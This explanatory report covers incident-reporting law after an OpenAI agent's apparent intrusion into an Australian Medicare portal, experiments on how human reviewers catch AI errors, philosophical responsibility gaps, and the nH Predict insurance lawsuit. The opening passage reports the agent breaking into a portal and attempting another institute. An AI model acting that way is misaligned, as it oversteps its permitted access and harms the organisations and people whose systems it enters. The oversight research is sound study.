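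Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. He later called the incident "minor" for personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The harm seems to have been small, but the delays would have been the same if the agent had opened patient records.

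### Who has to report an incident

Reporting duties make escalation beyond the organisation compulsory, but most of them wouldn't clearly have covered the Medicare portal.

Data breach law puts the main duty on the organisation that holds the data. Under the GDPR, that organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. A European agency in the position of Services Australia couldn't have notified the regulator in June, because it didn't know about the intrusion. If no personal data was involved, it might never have had to.

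California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at a statistics portal would probably not qualify.

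The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most powerful models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act also sets a reporting deadline for high-risk systems, normally 15 days, but the main requirements for those systems don't apply yet.

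Australia has no such duty for AI developers yet. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. As Bot Mutiny quotes it, the recommendation on reporting is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", though The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and is considering whether to require AI companies to notify it quickly of incidents.

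The UK has a similar gap. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. A planned cyber security law would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, but the law focuses on essential services, data centres and IT providers.

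| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Time limit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that controls the data | Personal data breaches | Normally 72 hours after becoming aware | In force |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force |
| AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
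| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | Normally up to 15 days | Main high-risk rules postponed |
| Australia's proposal | AI companies | To be decided | To be decided | Legislation planned for 2027 |
| UK cyber security bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | Serious attacks | 24 hours | Planned |

A government is even less likely to hear about a near miss, such as the agent's failed attempt on the first Australian institute. The Australian review recommends exploring legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, similar to existing limits on how the government may use information about cyber incidents. This could work better than a reporting duty alone, because outsiders often can't tell that a near miss occurred and a company has little reason to disclose one that might be used against it. In the UK, the committee also criticised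 the lack of mandatory reporting for near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

A deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, the government would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have brought the date forward to 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because both start at discovery. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run. In a non-binding international statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for real-time monitoring of agents and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. Governments could also give developers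 a 24-hour emergency contact without passing a new law.

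## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Escalating a case to a person helps only if that person notices what the AI system got wrong. Most frameworks give a reviewer the power to override the system and rely on the reviewer to use it when the system is wrong. In experiments, people catch many errors, but they also accept wrong answers that they would have avoided working alone.

Automation bias is the usual explanation for why reviewers miss AI errors. The standard definition, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when an insurance adjuster pays a fraudulent claim that raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when an adjuster refuses a valid burst-pipe claim on the system's advice, despite a plumber's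 report supporting it.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

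On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

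In one of the experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. On another task in the same experiment, which used photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

This complicates oversight, because an organisation often buys a system because it outperforms the staff. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy by spoiling several trivial cases may still be worth having if they stop one disastrous error. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health-care studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the team outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

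Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the pessimism is premature, because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

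Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its output. With both explanations and feedback, the human-AI combination beat the better of human or AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, but with explanations and no feedback it fell short by 0.31. The positive result is uncertain (plausible range −0.18 to 0.48), and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible. Berger and colleagues also cite an objection that some experiments didn't give participants enough information to identify the right answer, however rational they were, so those experiments can't show that people are poor reviewers.

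The objection is fair, but ordinary work may still resemble those experiments. For example, an adjuster who confirms a wrongful refusal hears nothing more about it unless the customer complains.

### A heart-sound system that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a good system starts to fail. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording,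 as an extra clue that the system was failing.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of the wrong recommendations in that block.

Half of the participants had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's. This is a common proposal for countering automation bias, and an obvious rule to try at the claims desk, but it didn't help here. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Their initial judgements did not become significantly less accurate over the session and were more accurate than their final ones, so some participants evidently changed right answers to wrong ones.

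Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own judgement began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants may have doubted themselves first, and suspect that the advertised 96% contributed.

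Review also lowered accuracy while the system was working well. In the first block, participants would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, but they scored 81%. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard when the AI performed well and the second when it performed poorly.

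A real malfunction would rarely reduce a system's performance from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline might be harder to notice, but a doctor in a clinic could also examine the patient, which the participants could not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers can miss a serious failure than it is of how often they would.

### Knee scans, where review worked better

In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read the scans once with AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. Clinicians using AI were 96.4% accurate, compared with 87.2% for clinicians without AI and about 91% for the AI alone.

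The published counts also show what happened when the AI was wrong.

| The AI's diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |

Clinicians using the AI correctly diagnosed two-thirds of the scans that it got wrong, but they would have diagnosed more of those scans correctly without it. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. Those readings make up almost half of the 290 mistakes that remained. The AI was still clearly worth using, because it corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times.

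The researchers had shown clinicians examples of AI mistakes and warned them not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses, but the AI still misled them most often when its confidence was low. Specialists adopted a wrong diagnosis an average of 1.6 times each, and clinicians from outside the specialty 4.5 times. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they are prone to automation bias is unlikely to reveal much.

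*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026) found the same problem when junior doctors used AI to classify deposits in neck arteries. In 33 of 800 readings (4.1%, compared with 1.7% in the knee study), they were right unaided and wrong with AI, typically where the written report was ambiguous. Results in mammography have been much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For experts, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

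Catch rates vary so much that an organisation can't assume a rate from another field applies to its own reviewers. The 60% used for the payment company is plausible, but a real company would have to measure its own rate.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists without AI misdiagnosed 20.6% of cases of a severely narrowed heart valve. The AI identified every case, but the cardiologists' reporting changed little after they saw its output, particularly among the most experienced. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would lead them to reject more good advice.

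### Hiring and software

*Check the box!* (2023) examined how people use an AI tool to preselect job applicants, and found that how intensively they verified the tool's output affected the quality of their decisions. Requiring a recruiter to approve each shortlist therefore achieves little if the recruiter doesn't check it. The study also found early evidence that both the software and the organisation of the work influence whether people check the output.

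Software errors are also hard to catch because the reviewer often has to produce the evidence of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken, or silently defective. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. They ran generic checks, didn't create a test that would have exposed the fault, or misread evidence of it.

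Giving reviewers a full record of the agent's work is not enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants who had a long display of the agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. An insurer's agent that takes 30 actions per claim could produce a similarly long display, and a reviewer could miss the word "gradual" in the middle of it.

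Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, and notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

### Why errors get through

Rare errors are hard to catch partly because it is usually sensible to trust an accurate system. Suppose the claims model is right 98% of the time, an adjuster working alone is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model is right and the adjuster wrong on 9.8% of claims (0.98 × 0.10), and the reverse happens on 1.8% (0.02 × 0.90). When they disagree, the model is therefore right about 84% of the time. An adjuster who always defers to the model will be right on 98% of claims but will catch none of the model's errors.

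The adjuster also gets little practice at spotting mistakes. Each adjuster, handling 40 claims a day, would see fewer than one wrong recommendation daily. Even the best block of the heart-sound experiment had far more errors, so the experiment can't show how attentive people remain after a month of correct answers.

Reviewers can also miss errors because they lack information. To see that the system is wrong, even an attentive reviewer needs an independent source, such as the family records available to child-welfare staff in Allegheny County. The AI's explanation is not necessarily a substitute. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised study of hospital clinicians in which deliberately biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy and image-based explanations did not prevent the decline.

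Time pressure can stop a reviewer from using available information. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)). The heart-sound participants, by contrast, could replay a recording as often as they liked. In the knee study, AI cut the average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. If a hospital fills the saved time with more scans, clinicians can't spend it on doubtful ones.

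Reviewers' own skills may also fade as they use AI. Sánchez reports that doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. This was one before-and-after study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

Penalties for disagreeing can stop reviewers from acting on errors they notice. Suppose an insurer blames an adjuster three times as heavily for a wrong override as for a wrong confirmation, because it attributes wrong confirmations partly to the model. An adjuster who considers only this blame would override only when at least 75% sure that the model is wrong. If wrong confirmations carry no blame, confirming is always safer for the adjuster. Laboratory participants don't risk a bonus by disagreeing, so the experiments probably understate this problem.

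### Green's case against oversight mandates

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys about 40 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. This makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm it does.

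Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a model that wrongly flags many honest claimants as fraudsters. Critics object, and the agency promises that an official will review every flag. If the official can't tell correct flags from wrong ones, the agency has quieted its critics without fixing the model. When an honest claimant later loses a benefit, the agency can blame the official who approved the decision.

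Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. In the knee study, clinicians correctly read most of the scans that the AI got wrong, so a policy requiring them to review its diagnoses would have been sound. But Green's remedy doesn't depend on oversight always failing. It moves the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to produce results like Wang and colleagues' for its own staff and system. This demand is reasonable because catch rates vary so widely.

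Approval before adoption can become outdated, because systems and staff change. A hospital could have tested the heart-sound system at 90% accuracy, won approval and then missed the sharp fall in accuracy, so the agency would have to repeat the test regularly. Green's proposal also concerns governments. A private insurer has no equivalent of a democratic vote, although a regulator could ask it for the same evidence.

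### Can better work design make oversight effective?

Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight of AI fails easily and that in some settings people may be unable to do it. They argue that organisations should design it as carefully as any other safety measure, with suitable staff, software and working conditions. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for human reviewers: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either could alone. An insurer that only needs adjusters to take over during a breakdown can train them for that, without expecting them to improve on every recommendation. Gaube and colleagues concede that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

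In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for errors there, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

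The participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues combined these requests with a model of good work from organisational psychology into twelve design considerations. At the claims desk, this might mean giving adjusters a list of the model's known weaknesses and time to discuss hard claims. The workshops show what reviewers found tolerable and useful, but not that they would catch more errors under the new design.

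Researchers have estimated the effects of other proposals, though mostly through simulations. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where its output was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Misled readings would fall from 132 to 77, while corrections would fall only from 833 to 806, reducing total mistakes by 8.6%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same readings to choose the scans and to calculate the benefit. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that withholding predictions helped when people were more accurate than the AI, but withholding nothing was better when the AI was more accurate.

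Schlicker and colleagues recommend moving part of the job to hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across thousands of patients. A doctor who sees ten recordings may not notice that a system has begun to miss murmurs, but someone who tracks the share of abnormal results each week might. This seems the most promising way to catch a gradual malfunction, but it helps less with an isolated error such as the burst-pipe refusal, which does not show up in weekly figures.

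The reply to Green is therefore plausible but has little evidence to support it. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) surveyed earlier reviews and found that they generally recommended remedies without evaluating whether those remedies worked. The heart-sound result is a reason to test even a sensible remedy before adopting it.

### Why the override rate is a weak measure

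To test a remedy, an organisation must measure how well its reviewers perform, and the override rate is the easiest measure to collect. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers of an AI system that produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Outputs overridden | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects 2% at random | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
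| Catches 60% of errors and overturns 1% of correct outputs | 21.8 | 12 | 9.8 |

The figures for the last two reviewers are averages. A random rejection has only a 2% chance of landing on an error, so 20 rejections catch an average of 0.4 errors. The reviewer who rejects at random does more harm than good, yet has the same override rate as the perfect reviewer. A manager who saw only the override rates could hardly tell any of the three reviewers apart.

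A change in the override rate does not have a clear meaning either. If the developer improves the model so that it makes 10 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 20, the override rate of a reviewer who catches every error and overturns nothing else will halve, which could look like growing complacency. Setting a minimum rate would be worse, because a reviewer could meet it by overturning correct outputs.

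An organisation needs to measure the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override and the share of correct outputs that they leave alone. Both measurements require knowing which outputs were wrong.

### Seeded errors, response times and outcome audits

To estimate how often adjusters catch AI errors, the insurer could take old claims with established outcomes, attach wrong recommendations to some of them and mix them into the adjusters' queue. If adjusters override 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If they override six of ten, the range is roughly 30% to 90%. The software must intercept these claims after the adjusters review them so that no customer receives a false refusal.

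The heart-sound experiment was in effect a test of this kind, since the researchers had edited the AI's recommendations. Such a test measures how people respond to planted errors, and real errors may be subtler, especially if the planted ones imitate mistakes that somebody noticed. Planting also makes errors more common, and reviewers who know about the test may pay closer attention than usual. The insurer should also include old claims with correct recommendations, because otherwise an adjuster who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

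Response times are easier to collect, and they can reveal reviews that can't have been genuine. If the burst-pipe file takes two minutes to read and the adjuster approves the refusal in four seconds, the adjuster hasn't read it. Outside such extremes, speed shows little about quality. In the knee study, specialists without AI took 8.8 seconds per scan and were right 96.5% of the time, while clinicians from outside the specialty took 16.1 seconds and were right 79.0% of the time. A long review time may also include time the adjuster spent away from the open file.

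An outcome audit compares decisions with what later turned out to be true. It is the only one of these checks that examines the system's real errors and their consequences, but it is slow and needs large samples. Suppose the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer catches 12 of them and overturns nothing else. Eight of the 988 approved outputs are then wrong. An auditor who examines 100 of those 988 at random has about a 43% chance of finding no errors, and could then easily conclude that the reviewer misses nothing.

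Some outcomes also never come to light. If the insurer pays a bad claim, evidence of fraud may emerge later. If it refuses a good one and the customer gives up, the refusal stays on file as correct. An audit that relies on complaints will miss many of the errors that hurt customers most. The insurer could have experienced adjusters reassess a random sample of refusals without seeing the model's recommendation or the original decision. At twelve minutes each, 100 refusals would take 20 hours. Even then, the second adjuster would probably refuse the claim as well if the plumber's report never reached the file.

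## Why responsibility goes missing in shared decisions

Suppose the insurer's AI agent mistakes the plumber's report for an invoice and stores it outside the burst-pipe file. The adjuster spends twelve minutes on the file, finds nothing that contradicts the photographs and confirms the refusal. The provider's engineers had tested the agent on thousands of documents without seeing this mistake. The customer loses €6,000 because of a mistake that nobody involved knew about.

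The insurer may still owe the money, but moral responsibility is harder to assign. Some philosophers think AI systems cause harms for which nobody had the knowledge and control that blame usually requires.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, was writing about machines that learn, such as neural networks, long before current AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

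1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

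The second step is easy to overstate. An insurer that has tested its model knows roughly how many claims the model will get wrong, though not which ones. In the earlier arithmetic, the model flagged 8% of good claims, or about 29 a day. If the head of claims let it refuse claims alone, the insurer could foresee those wrongful refusals. Similarly, having no particular child in mind doesn't excuse a driver who speeds past a school. The argument is stronger for errors of a kind nobody had reason to expect, which may include the misfiled report.

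### Replies to the argument

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the claim about control. In his example, a military commander who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't direct everything it does but does control whether it inflicts harm. Himmelreich argues that people can be responsible because they are in command. The head of claims has similar control, since they can raise the model's threshold or stop using the model. This answers only part of the first step, because a manager who had control but no reason to expect an error still has an excuse.

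Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) rejects the fixed test in the first step and treats responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new technologies. On this view, a customer who demands an explanation and gets the insurer to correct its software is already taking part in that process, even if nobody foresaw the error. The customer might reply that correcting the software is no substitute for a person admitting they did wrong.

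*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) also denies that there is a gap, but without extending responsibility to machines. Reactive attitudes are responses such as anger, which make sense towards people but not towards a car that breaks down. The paper argues that a detached attitude is appropriate towards AI systems too, so these systems don't undermine how we hold people responsible. It can deny the conclusion without rejecting the fourth step.

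In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps haven't made clear when they occur and still need to explain why they would matter. He finds the usual worries about their consequences unconvincing.

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps occur but denies that they are always bad. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) is about decisions in which important moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. Choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed would be an example. Danaher thinks that handing some of these choices to a machine could spare people a burden. His argument doesn't apply to the burst-pipe claim, which has a right answer that the insurer got wrong.

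*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) takes the responsibility gap in medicine seriously and proposes that the people involved voluntarily accept responsibility for errors they aren't strictly to blame for. The head of claims could do this by telling the customer that the mistake was the insurer's, and paying. But an organisation that benefits when nobody is responsible has little reason to accept responsibility voluntarily.

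### Four gaps at the claims desk

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate about responsibility for AI has treated at least four connected problems as one, although they have different technical and organisational causes.

- A **culpability gap** is the problem Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. It would arise at the claims desk if neither the engineers, the managers nor the adjuster had any reason to expect the agent to misfile the report.
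- In a **moral accountability gap**, people can't explain their part in a decision to those it affects. The customer phones to ask why the insurer refused the claim, and the adjuster can say only that the model classed the damage as gradual.
- A **public accountability gap** is a similar failure in public institutions, where citizens can't get an explanation from officials. A private insurer has no voters to answer to, but there is a close parallel if a regulator asks how many refusals involved missing documents and nobody has kept the records.
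- An **active responsibility gap** opens before any harm occurs, when people don't recognise a duty to prevent it, or lack the means or motivation. The engineers assume that adjusters will notice a missing report, while the adjusters assume that the agent has filed everything.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the insurer announces that the head of claims answers for every refusal, the customer knows whom to blame but may still get no explanation. The active responsibility gap is probably the best one to work on first, because closing it can prevent the wrongful refusal. To close it, the insurer would need to make someone responsible for checking that every document a customer uploads appears in the file.

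### Many hands and crumple zones

Often someone is responsible but is hard to identify. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Software adds more contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

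In the insurance claim example, an engineer might have skipped a test on scanned reports, a manager might have shortened the trial period, and an adjuster might have noticed an odd gap in the file and let it pass. Each mistake was small, and the claim would not have been refused without all three. All three people share the blame, and the insurer could trace much of it with good records, even though the customer can feel that no one is responsible. A true responsibility gap would remain even if investigators knew everything that had happened.

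Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had little control. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Many accounts nevertheless attributed the accident to operator error.

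The adjuster who never received the plumber's report would be in a crumple zone if the insurer disciplined them for the refusal, but an adjuster who ignored the report would not, because they could have prevented the error. The Uber safety driver is harder to classify. The driver's job was to watch the road, and they could brake, but people monitor badly when they have nothing to do for long periods.

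### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the nearest human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine.

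When only one driver made a mistake, for example because the second driver took over a car on a safe course, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both made a mistake, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, participants blamed the machine less if it shared the car with a human.

Awad and colleagues worry that the public will under-react to faulty automation in cars, and that juries would therefore be a poor way to set safety standards. When an insurance adjuster confirms a model's wrong recommendation, both the adjuster and the model have made a mistake. If people judge insurance as they judge driving, they will put too little blame on the model and, as a result, on the insurer that chose it.

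People aren't always lenient towards machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even in situations that are harder for the vehicle. People may therefore blame a machine less because a human also erred, but the two studies used different scenarios and can't establish this together.

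Professionals who reject a system's advice may be judged less favourably than those who accept it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not improve their judgement of the doctor to a comparable degree. An adjuster who expects to be judged this way has another reason to confirm what the model recommends.

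All of these participants read about invented cases. Their answers show who people are likely to blame, which may be very different from who deserves it.

### The nH Predict dispute

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In November 2023, his family and another patient's family sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

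The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, naviHealth software that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. An investigation by the health news outlet STAT found that employees were under pressure to use the technology to cut costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. Former naviHealth employees also told STAT that after UnitedHealth took over, the focus moved from helping patients to making money and keeping stays short (Thubron, *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*).

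HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. That would leave very little room for judgement. If the target applied to the average over 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, the margin would be 20 days out of 2,000. One patient who needed three weeks more than predicted would exceed it.

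UnitedHealth Group describes the process differently in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't determine that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient "without relying on nH Predict". The software helps staff and families plan the patient's discharge. It also helps coordinators choose when to review whether the patient still needs care, though the company says the coordinator's clinical judgement determines the schedule.

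Both accounts could be largely true. Suppose the software predicts that a patient will leave on day 17. The coordinator schedules a review around that day and, because of a target, has a reason to refer the case to a physician instead of approving another week. A physician who has never seen the prediction reads the file and denies further care. Had the software predicted 40 days, the case might not have reached a physician until much later. The prediction would have affected who faced a possible denial, and when, even though no physician relied on it. The insurer's agent has similar influence when it classifies a leak as "gradual" before the adjuster opens the file.

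The published figures don't show how often this happened. The lawsuit's widely quoted "90% error rate" is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and by the complaint's estimate, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but many others with good cases may have been too ill to try.

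A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). This is more informative than the reversal rate. But UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so the increase alone isn't enough to tell which of them caused it.

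### Where the case stands

In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but two contract claims survived. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the main question is whether it kept that promise.

The March 2026 order requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose who sits on its internal AI Review Board and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on this care. It doesn't have to disclose the source code. The court expressly left open whether the software makes coverage decisions.

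The families argue that members overpaid because their premiums covered a review process that the company replaced with software (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On this view, a human decision was part of what members had bought, so they lost something even if a physician would also have denied their care. The company asked to argue in response that courts can't second-guess premiums filed with regulators, and on 1 September 2026 the court let it amend its defence.

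The lawsuit is still far from a verdict. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, since Georgetown Law's list of filings includes another scheduling order from 18 September.

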